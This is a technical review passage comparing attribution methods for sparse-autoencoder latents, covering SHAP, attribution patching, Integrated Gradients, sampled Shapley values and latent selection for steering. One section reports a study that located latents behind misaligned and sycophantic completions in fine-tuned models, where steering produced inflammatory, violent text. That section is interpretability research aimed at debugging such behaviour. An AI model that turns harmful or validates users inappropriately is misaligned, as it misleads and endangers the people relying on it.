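The omitted-variable term depends on correlations between latents, which SAEs can produce in at least two ways. In feature splitting, several latents share one concept, and each covers some of its cases. In feature absorption, a latent for a general concept stays off in cases that a more specific latent covers. Guo and colleagues mention both as ways a concept can spread over latents with dependent scores.

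In their data, for the median selected latent, other directions that the SAE uses predict about 99% of the variance in its score. This figure overstates how closely the latents' activations are related, because the scores are projections onto decoder vectors, and those vectors overlap. But it is the right measure of dependence for a probe that uses these scores.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence of splitting in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated sentences with a known voice, tense, sentiment and domain, and examined several kinds of SAE for Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most latents responded to only one of these concepts, but each concept was spread over many latents, and a probe needed at least ten of them before adding more made little difference.

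Splitting a concept across several latents lowers its place in a SHAP ranking. Suppose one latent is active on 10% of texts, and a larger SAE replaces it with ten latents, each active on a different 1%. With the same activation $a$ and weight $w$, the mean absolute SHAP falls from $0.18\,a|w|$ for the single latent to about $0.02\,a|w|$ for each of the ten. The average effect of ablating one latent also falls to a tenth, so splitting doesn't by itself make SHAP disagree with ablation. They disagree if the language model uses all ten latents but an L1 penalty leaves only three in the probe, because the other seven then get zero SHAP even though ablating them still affects the model.

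Absorption can make the SHAP values for a single text misleading. Suppose a general latent for praise stays off on the word "charming" because a separate "charming" latent fires instead. The decoder vector of the "charming" latent then includes the praise direction. On a review that says "charming", the inactive praise latent gets a small negative SHAP value if its weight is positive. The review therefore appears to lack praise, although later layers receive the praise direction from the "charming" latent.

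Mueller and colleagues found that most latents that respond to a single concept still affect several when used for steering, even if the SAE's training data contained no correlations between the concepts. For example, steering with a latent for positive sentiment could also change a sentence's tense. A single readout such as "wonderful" minus "awful" would miss this side effect, so a ranking can predict the readout well and still be a poor guide to controlling one concept.

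### General objections to Shapley explanations

Some critics object to using Shapley values to explain any model, with or without an SAE. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) argues that each way of filling in absent features has serious drawbacks. Besides the problems with marginal and conditional values described earlier, it points out that conditional values change when someone adds a redundant feature.

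In the example of Ann and Bob, Ann alone earns 10, Bob alone earns 20 and together they earn 50, so Ann's Shapley value is 20 and Bob's is 30. Now Bob brings a twin who can replace him but adds nothing when Bob is already there. Ann comes first in a third of the arrival orders and adds 10. In the other two thirds she arrives after at least one twin and adds 30, so her value rises to 23.3. The twins get 13.3 each. Their combined value is 26.7, less than the 30 Bob had before his twin joined, although neither the work nor the total has changed.

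Conditional SHAP values behave the same way when two latents are duplicates, so splitting a latent can change the credit assigned to unrelated latents. Marginal values on a linear probe don't have this problem, since each latent's value depends only on its own weight, activation and background mean.

One proposed solution is to give up the symmetry axiom. Asymmetric Shapley values average only over orders in which causes come before their effects, so a feature that merely copies another gets no credit. Kumar and colleagues reply that the results depend heavily on how much the analyst knows about the causes. The method is of little use for latents at one layer and token, because the encoder computes all of them from the same vector and none of them causes another.

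Other critics question whether Shapley values measure relevance at all. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* and its follow-up paper define a feature as relevant if it appears in at least one minimal rule that guarantees the prediction.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that, for some functions, an irrelevant feature has a nonzero Shapley value while a relevant one has a value of zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can rank above relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables.

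Suppose a classifier calls a review positive if it contains praise or lacks negation, and a review contains both praise and negation. Praise alone guarantees the positive label, so negation is irrelevant under this definition. If all four combinations are equally common in the background, the Shapley values are 3/8 for praise and −1/8 for negation. Negation's value is negative because negation makes a positive label less likely when it isn't known whether the review contains praise. These values are a reasonable measure of how each feature moves the prediction away from the average, but they are wrong as a guide to which features guarantee the label. The proofs show only that such functions exist, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves open how common they are.

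*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) presents the objection that matters most for steering. It considers methods that, like SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have two properties. First, the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. The task is to use a feature's attribution to tell whether slightly increasing the feature raises or lowers the output.

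You can't always tell from a latent's SHAP value whether increasing the latent will raise or lower the output. Suppose the output depends on one latent, with baseline 0 and activation 2. It could be $x/2$, or it could be $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, which rises to 2 at $x = 1$ and then falls. Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the activation, so the latent's SHAP value is 1 in both cases. Increasing the latent further raises the output of the first function but lowers that of the second.

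Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if the possible models include enough piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks do, any attribution is compatible with any behaviour near the input. If a test uses only the attribution to tell rising functions from falling ones, the shares of each that it identifies correctly add up to at most 1 in the worst case, which is no better than guessing.

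Trained networks may not resemble the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on eight standard datasets of tables and images to test them. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing. Simple gradients sometimes did better on the tables, but every method they tried was close to guessing on the images.

The theorem applies to a neural-network probe and to the model game. It doesn't cover linear models, so it is no objection to SHAP on a linear probe. Running the language model on edited activations solves the problem of missing information, but a latent's Shapley value can still be positive even when increasing the latent further would lower the output.

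The theorem is less of a problem for ablation than for steering. In the example with two functions, setting the latent to zero lowers the output by 1 in both cases, which matches the SHAP value. With several interacting latents the match is no longer exact, but SHAP still compares a latent's presence with its absence, which is closer to ablation than to steering. Xie and Al-Moubayed's main test used steering, so SHAP may have done worse on it than it would have on a full set of ablations.

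When no attribution method is reliable, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and running the model many times on changed inputs. For steering, this means adding a latent's decoder vector at several strengths and recording the output each time. This takes too much computation for thousands of latents but is practical for a shortlist.

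## Attribution computed on the language model itself

Ablating or steering thousands of latents one at a time takes too many runs of the model, so researchers commonly estimate all the effects at once from the gradient of the model's output, then intervene only on the most promising latents. These estimates account for the layers after the SAE. In tests by Guo and colleagues, they predicted the direction of ablation effects much better than a probe did.

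### Attribution patching step by step

Attribution patching assumes that the output changes in proportion to the latent. For one sentence, the steps are:

1. Run the model, save the residual stream $h_t$ at the chosen layer for each token $t$, and encode it with the SAE to get the activations $x_{j,t}$.
2. Compute the readout $\psi$, such as the score of "wonderful" minus the score of "awful", and run one backward pass to get its gradient $g_t$ with respect to $h_t$.
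3. Take the dot product of $g_t$ and the latent's decoder vector $d_j$, which gives the change in the readout per unit of the latent.
4. Multiply this by the planned change in the latent. The change is $-x_{j,t}$ for zero ablation, $\mu_j - x_{j,t}$ for mean ablation, and the amount added for steering.
5. Add up the results over the tokens at which the intervention acts.

If $x'_{j,t}$ is the activation after the change, the predicted effect is

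$$\hat e_j = \sum_t \big(x'_{j,t} - x_{j,t}\big)\; g_t^\top d_j$$

Step 3 scores all the latents in a single matrix multiplication, so scoring 32,768 latents takes hardly more time than scoring one. The gradient comes from the model's real activations, which include the SAE's reconstruction error.

For example, suppose the residual stream has only three dimensions. At the last token, the gradient is $g = (0.5, -0.2, 0.1)$ and the latent's decoder vector is $d = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$. Their dot product is 0.30 + 0 + 0.08 = 0.38. The latent's activation is 2, and its mean activation is 0.1.

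| Planned intervention | Change in the latent | Predicted change in the readout |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | −2 | −0.76 |
| Mean ablation | −1.9 | −0.72 |
| Steering by 1 | +1 | +0.38 |

Suppose the latent also has an activation of 0.5 at an earlier token, where the dot product is −0.2. Zero ablation at that token should raise the readout by 0.10, so ablating the latent at both tokens should change the readout by −0.66.

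Marks and colleagues mostly use pairs of sentences, such as one beginning "The teacher" and one beginning "The teachers". The planned change replaces a latent's activation in the first sentence with its activation in the second. If the readout is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is", the scores show which latents carry the difference between singular and plural. Computing the scores takes two forward passes and one backward pass. For a sentence without a partner, they use zero ablation.

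They also compared the estimates with exact effects on 30 sentences. The estimates were generally accurate, but too small for the first layer's MLP (the part of the layer that processes each token separately) and for the residual stream in early layers. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports a second test of 303 ablations in Pythia-410M, each of one latent in one context. The sizes of the predicted and measured effects had a correlation of 0.987. This correlation isn't directly comparable with those of about 0.2 to 0.3 for SHAP, because Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged over sentences and steered instead of ablating. Still, the result is good evidence that one backward pass can rank single ablations.

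Attribution patching needs a readout that can either rise or fall. It can't estimate how much an ablation changes the model's predictions overall, because the usual measure, KL divergence, is zero before the edit and can only rise, so its gradient at that point is zero for every latent. The Pythia-410M study instead used a second-order estimate, which had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured divergence. Activation strength alone had a correlation of 0.896 with it, so much of the variation between ablations came from how strongly the latents fired.

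### Integrated Gradients and the SAE's error

Attribution patching can fail when the readout levels off. Suppose a latent has an activation of 2 and the readout is the smaller of that activation and 1. The gradient at 2 is zero, so attribution patching predicts that ablating the latent has no effect, but ablation lowers the readout from 1 to 0.

Integrated Gradients reduces this problem by averaging the gradient at several points between the changed activations $x'$ and the actual ones $x$. For latents at one token, the version that Marks and colleagues use is

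$$\hat e_j = (x'_j - x_j)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \frac{\partial \psi}{\partial x_j}\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{N}(x - x')\Big)$$

with $N = 10$. In the example, the ten points are 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1.8. The gradient is 1 at the five points below 1 and 0 at the others, so its average is ½. The predicted effect is −2 × ½ = −1, which is correct.

Ten-step Integrated Gradients takes ten forward and ten backward passes per sentence for a single layer. Each layer needs a separate calculation because changing an early latent also changes the later ones. Marks and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients was much more accurate in the early parts of the network where attribution patching had underestimated effects, and they used it for their main experiments.

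They score the SAE's error $\varepsilon$ as a separate unit, using the same calculation, except that the planned change is a vector, so they take its dot product with the average gradient. If the error at the last token is $(0.2, -0.5, 0.1)$ and the average gradient is the $g$ from the first example, removing the error should change the readout by −(0.10 + 0.10 + 0.01) = −0.21. That is more than a quarter of the effect of ablating the latent in that example.

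To test whether the highest-scoring units account for the model's behaviour, Marks and colleagues set all other units to their means and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb form remained in new sentences. About 100 units preserved more than half of that preference in Pythia-70M, and about 500 did so in Gemma-2-2B. With neurons instead of latents, preserving half took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B. The comparison favours the latents somewhat, because some of the 100 or 500 units are error terms, each of which stands for a whole vector. When the researchers removed the error terms of the residual-stream SAEs, performance fell severely.

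### Estimating Shapley values of the model's output

One can estimate Shapley values for the language model's own output by sampling random orders of the latents, as suggested earlier for the small probe. Gradient methods don't compute these values. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) describes the sampling procedure, which dates from 2009, for input features. To apply it to latents, one removes the contributions of all the chosen ones from the residual stream, then restores them one at a time in each sampled order, running the rest of the model after each restoration.

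With 116 latents, each order takes 117 runs, including the one with all the latents removed. For 100 orders and 100 sentences, that is 1.17 million forward passes. Attribution patching takes one forward and one backward pass per sentence. A backward pass takes about twice the computation of a forward pass, so sampling Shapley values takes about 3,900 times as much computation as attribution patching. If the sentences average 25 tokens, the model processes about 29 million tokens during sampling. A single modern GPU could do this in minutes for GPT-2 Small, but a model with 9 billion parameters would take an hour or more.

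If absent latents are set to zero, inactive latents can be left out to reduce the number of runs, because removing them changes nothing and their Shapley values are zero. On average, only 23 of Xie and Al-Moubayed's 116 latents are active in a sentence, so leaving out the rest reduces the total to about 240,000 runs. Each run can also start from the SAE's layer, because the earlier layers don't change.

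Using each random order together with its reverse saves even more runs. Suppose the latents interact only in pairs. In the first order, a latent gets its own effect plus its interactions with the latents restored before it. In the reverse order, it gets its own effect plus its interactions with the others. The average is its own effect plus half of each of its interactions, which is its exact Shapley value. One order and its reverse would then be enough, and 100 sentences would take about 4,800 runs. If the latents also interact in larger groups, repeating this with new orders shows how much the estimates vary.

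### When interactions justify the cost

If the latents did not interact, each latent's Shapley value would equal the effect of ablating it alone. Ablating all 116 latents separately takes 11,600 runs for 100 sentences, or about 2,300 if one skips the inactive latents, so there would be no reason to sample orders of ablation.

Interactions matter most when one latent can replace another. Suppose two latents each have an activation of 1, and the readout is their sum, capped at 1. Removing either latent alone leaves the readout at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0.

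| Method | Score of each latent | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating one latent | 0 | The effect of removing it alone |
| Attribution patching | 0 | The slope at the actual activations |
| Shapley value | ½ | Its share of the effect of removing both |
| Integrated Gradients, moving both latents together | ½ | Its share of the effect of removing both |

Scores in the table are positive when a latent raises the readout. The Shapley values show that both latents are important, which the single ablations miss, but they are wrong as predictions of the effect of removing only one. Integrated Gradients gives the same answer here with far fewer runs. It won't always match the Shapley values, but it is a quick first test for latents that can replace each other.

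*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found a similar pattern in latents associated with French. In some layers, ablating the top two French latents together increased the model's loss on French text by more than the sum of the increases from ablating each one separately. On Spanish and Japanese text, the joint effect was roughly equal to the sum of the separate effects. The two latents seem to interact mainly on French text, where both are likely to be active.

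Ma and colleagues measured interactions in the model game more systematically. For each prompt, they used 256 random coalitions to fit their additive model and a second model that also included every pair of latents. They then used both models to predict the outputs for another 128 coalitions. They didn't compute Shapley values, but each coefficient in the additive model similarly estimates a latent's average effect over the coalitions, with different weights.

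Across 18 combinations of model and task, the additive model's predictions for unseen coalitions had an average rank correlation of 0.978 with the measured outputs, compared with 0.996 for the pairwise model. Interactions therefore explain little about which of the active latents support an output. Attribution patching can still be inaccurate when effects are additive, because it uses the gradient at one point, which may differ from the coefficients the additive model learned from actual removals.

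Interactions were much stronger when Ma and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B with combinations of 16 published latents and measured the effect on 1,400 multiple-choice questions. For new combinations, the additive model's predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.587 with the results. The pairwise model reached 0.779 but still missed 39% of the variation, so anyone steering with several latents should test the combination itself. Interactions were usually weaker in later layers and when the researchers removed only half of each contribution, so additive estimates need the most checking in early layers and for large edits.

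*MinShap* assumes that the effects of SAE latents are approximately additive. This makes the framework easier to justify but removes much of the reason to prefer Shapley values to single ablations. Xie and Al-Moubayed note that gradient methods may miss nonlinear interactions. SHAP on their probes can't detect them either, because it covers only interactions inside the probe.

### Comparing misaligned and aligned completions

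Gradient-based attribution has had a practical test at OpenAI. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, looked for latents that make a model give harmful answers. Their SAEs typically have 2 million latents, too many to ablate one by one. For each completion, they computed the gradient $g_t$ of the model's loss, which is lower when the completion is more likely. A latent's score at a token of the prompt is

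$$\delta_{j,t} = -(g_t^\top d_j)\,\big((h_t - \bar h)^\top d_j\big)$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation over many prompts. A positive score means that setting the latent's direction to its mean should make the completion less likely. The formula uses the projection of the residual stream onto the decoder vector, not the latent's activation in the SAE. This is simpler, but it means that a latent that is off can still get a high score if its decoder vector overlaps with those of active latents.

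They sampled a misaligned and an aligned completion for the same prompt and subtracted the aligned completion's score from the misaligned one's. Suppose that at a prompt token the projection is 1.5 above its mean, and the gradient along the latent's direction is −0.4 for the misaligned completion and 0.1 for the aligned one. The scores are 0.6 and −0.15, so the difference is 0.75. The prompt comes before the completion, so its activations are the same in both cases and comparing them would show no difference. The difference in scores comes entirely from the gradients.

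The first experiment used a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged the score differences over 35 pairs of completions and took the 100 latents with the largest averages. They then used each latent to steer this model away from misalignment and to steer a separate model without the problem towards it, and had GPT-5 grade the new answers. The second experiment repeated this procedure with 148 pairs for a model that sometimes validated a user's beliefs inappropriately.

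For comparison, they steered with the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the misaligned and the aligned model. In both experiments, more of the latents chosen by attribution changed the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. Steering gives strong evidence that the chosen latents affect the behaviour, because it measures new completions rather than the quantity used for selection. It gives weaker evidence that using gradients caused the better results, because the activation set also came from comparing two models, while the attribution set came from comparing two kinds of completion.

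The same latent ranked first by attribution in both experiments. Steering with it also produced the largest increases in both behaviours, 53% for misalignment and 40% for undesirable validation. GPT-5 described the texts that most activate the latent as long political arguments. Steering with it produced aggressive and inflammatory writing, sometimes with violent rhetoric. A search for latents with labels about flattery or bad health advice would probably have missed it.

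Dupre la Tour and Mossing also distinguish attribution from the gradient alone. A large gradient means a latent could make a completion more likely, even if the latent is currently off. A large attribution also requires the latent to be active, so it better explains why the model produced a completion. They therefore recommend computing attributions on completions the model itself produced.

### Choosing a latent to steer

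For steering, the output score from Arad and colleagues doesn't need any examples of the target behaviour. They compute it by strongly amplifying one latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and finding which of the latent's 20 favoured tokens the model now ranks highest. If that token has probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, its support is

$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

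The output score is $P$ with amplification minus $P$ without it. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so even a rank of 1,000 lowers $P$ by only 0.4%, and the score nearly equals the gain in probability. Computing the score takes one run per latent, plus one shared run without amplification.

Arad and colleagues first tested the output score by steering two Gemma 2 models with randomly sampled latents. They generated 50 short texts with each latent and counted how often its 20 favoured tokens appeared. These tokens appeared an average of about 0.5 to 0.6 times per text for all latents and 1.1 to 1.4 times for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Filtering the same number of latents at random did not significantly change the average. The result is partly due to the test's design, because the output score and the count use the same list of tokens.

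AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is a more independent test. A judge model rates whether the steered text includes the target concept, follows the instructions and reads fluently, and the three ratings combine into a score from 0 to 2. The results are for two layers of Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, AxBench's original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
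| SAE latents, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA (a light form of fine-tuning) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe is relative to AxBench's original result. Compared with their own run without a filter, the score rose by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The filter also excludes concepts whose latents score too low, while prompting and fine-tuning have to handle all of them. The output score is still useful for avoiding latents that can't steer, but asking the model for the concept works much better.

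In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the output score on 90 SAEs for three models and compared it with their own selection rule. Their rule amplifies a latent and measures the change in $-\ln p$, where $p$ is now the probability of the most likely next token. If that probability falls from 0.5 to 0.2, for example, the change is 0.92. A large change in either direction suggests that the latent has a strong effect, but it doesn't show which concept the latent promotes.

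| Latents used for steering | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The output score again improved steering considerably. Wang and colleagues say their own rule improves on it by 52.52%, but they got this number by subtracting the output score's percentage gain over no selection from their rule's. In their table, their rule's scores are 41%, 37% and 13% higher than the output score's. Some of this improvement may come from the selection procedure, which tries several groups of latents and keeps the one that steers best.

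Wang and colleagues also found that SAEs with more interpretable latents were only slightly better for steering, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.30. When they selected latents by change in confidence, the correlation fell to 0.08, which isn't significantly different from zero, so a clear label is a poor reason to choose a latent for steering.

### What knockoff tests control

Knockoff tests address the separate problem that, among thousands of latents, some will appear related to a label by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* applies them to 4,096 sentences from SST-2. It takes the 512 latents with the highest average activation at layer 3 of Pythia-70M and, without using the sentiment labels, generates a synthetic copy, or knockoff, of each. The knockoffs imitate the correlations among the real latents.

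A logistic regression then receives all 1,024 variables. Each latent's statistic $W_j$ is the size of its weight minus the size of its copy's weight. If a latent has no information about the label beyond what the other latents provide, it and its copy are equally likely to get the larger weight. The number of strongly negative statistics is therefore an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. The test uses the lowest threshold $\tau$ that satisfies

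$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -\tau\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge \tau\}} \le 0.1$$

The threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed. This rule implies that at most 11 latents had a statistic of −0.158 or lower. If the assumptions hold, the expected share of false discoveries among the selected latents is at most 10%.

The guarantee's main assumption is that the copies have the right joint distribution with the real latents. The study generates the copies from a normal distribution, but SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero, so the guarantee may not hold. The result also comes from a single random set of copies, and a different set could change which latents are selected.

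The test doesn't support the paper's conclusion that about 75% of the 512 latents carry no relevant signal, because it limits false discoveries but not missed ones. A relevant latent can fail the test because its effect is small or because it shares its information with other latents. The initial selection also excludes latents with low average activation, including ones that rarely fire but might be decisive when they do.

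Even a perfect knockoff test would show only that latents are associated with human labels, as the paper acknowledges. The test could help remove chance associations from a list of candidate latents, but the remaining latents would still need to be tested by intervention.

### Checking an attribution and choosing a method

Gradient-based scores also need checking, because different versions can disagree. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared Integrated Gradients with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves total attribution from layer to layer. The paper used both methods to score attention heads and MLP blocks in five models on six tasks. On the same example, the two methods' scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36.

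They also found that important components aren't necessarily specific to a task. Ablating the components that Integrated Gradients selected for a task reduced accuracy on it by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating those selected for other tasks. Individual neurons were much more specific, but few of them recurred from one example to the next. In their preliminary results, sparse features weren't both specific and recurrent either. A latent that matters for sentiment should therefore also be tested on an unrelated task, in case it is generally important.

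The ablations in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* are a good example of how to check a ranking, because they keep the SAE's error and include matched random sets of latents. In one task, ablating nine selected latents reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating the matched sets left it at 93.6% on average. Accuracy starts at 100% because the test includes only examples the model originally got right.

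The costs below are for 116 latents and 100 sentences.

| Question | Method | Cost | Check it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which latents explain the probe's prediction? | SHAP on the probe | 100 forward passes to record activations, plus the probe's own runs | Repeat with new background data and a refitted probe |
| Which latents might affect the model's output? | Attribution patching | 100 forward and 100 backward passes | Ablate the top latents and matched random sets |
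| What will ablating one latent do? | Attribution patching, or Integrated Gradients where the output may level off | 100 forward and 100 backward passes, or ten times as many | Run the ablation on a sample of sentences |
| How should one divide a joint effect among latents? | Sampled Shapley values | About 4,800 to 1.17 million forward passes | Repeat with new orders and ablate the top latents together |
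| Which latent is best for steering? | Output score | 117 forward passes on a short prompt | Steer at several strengths and read the resulting text |
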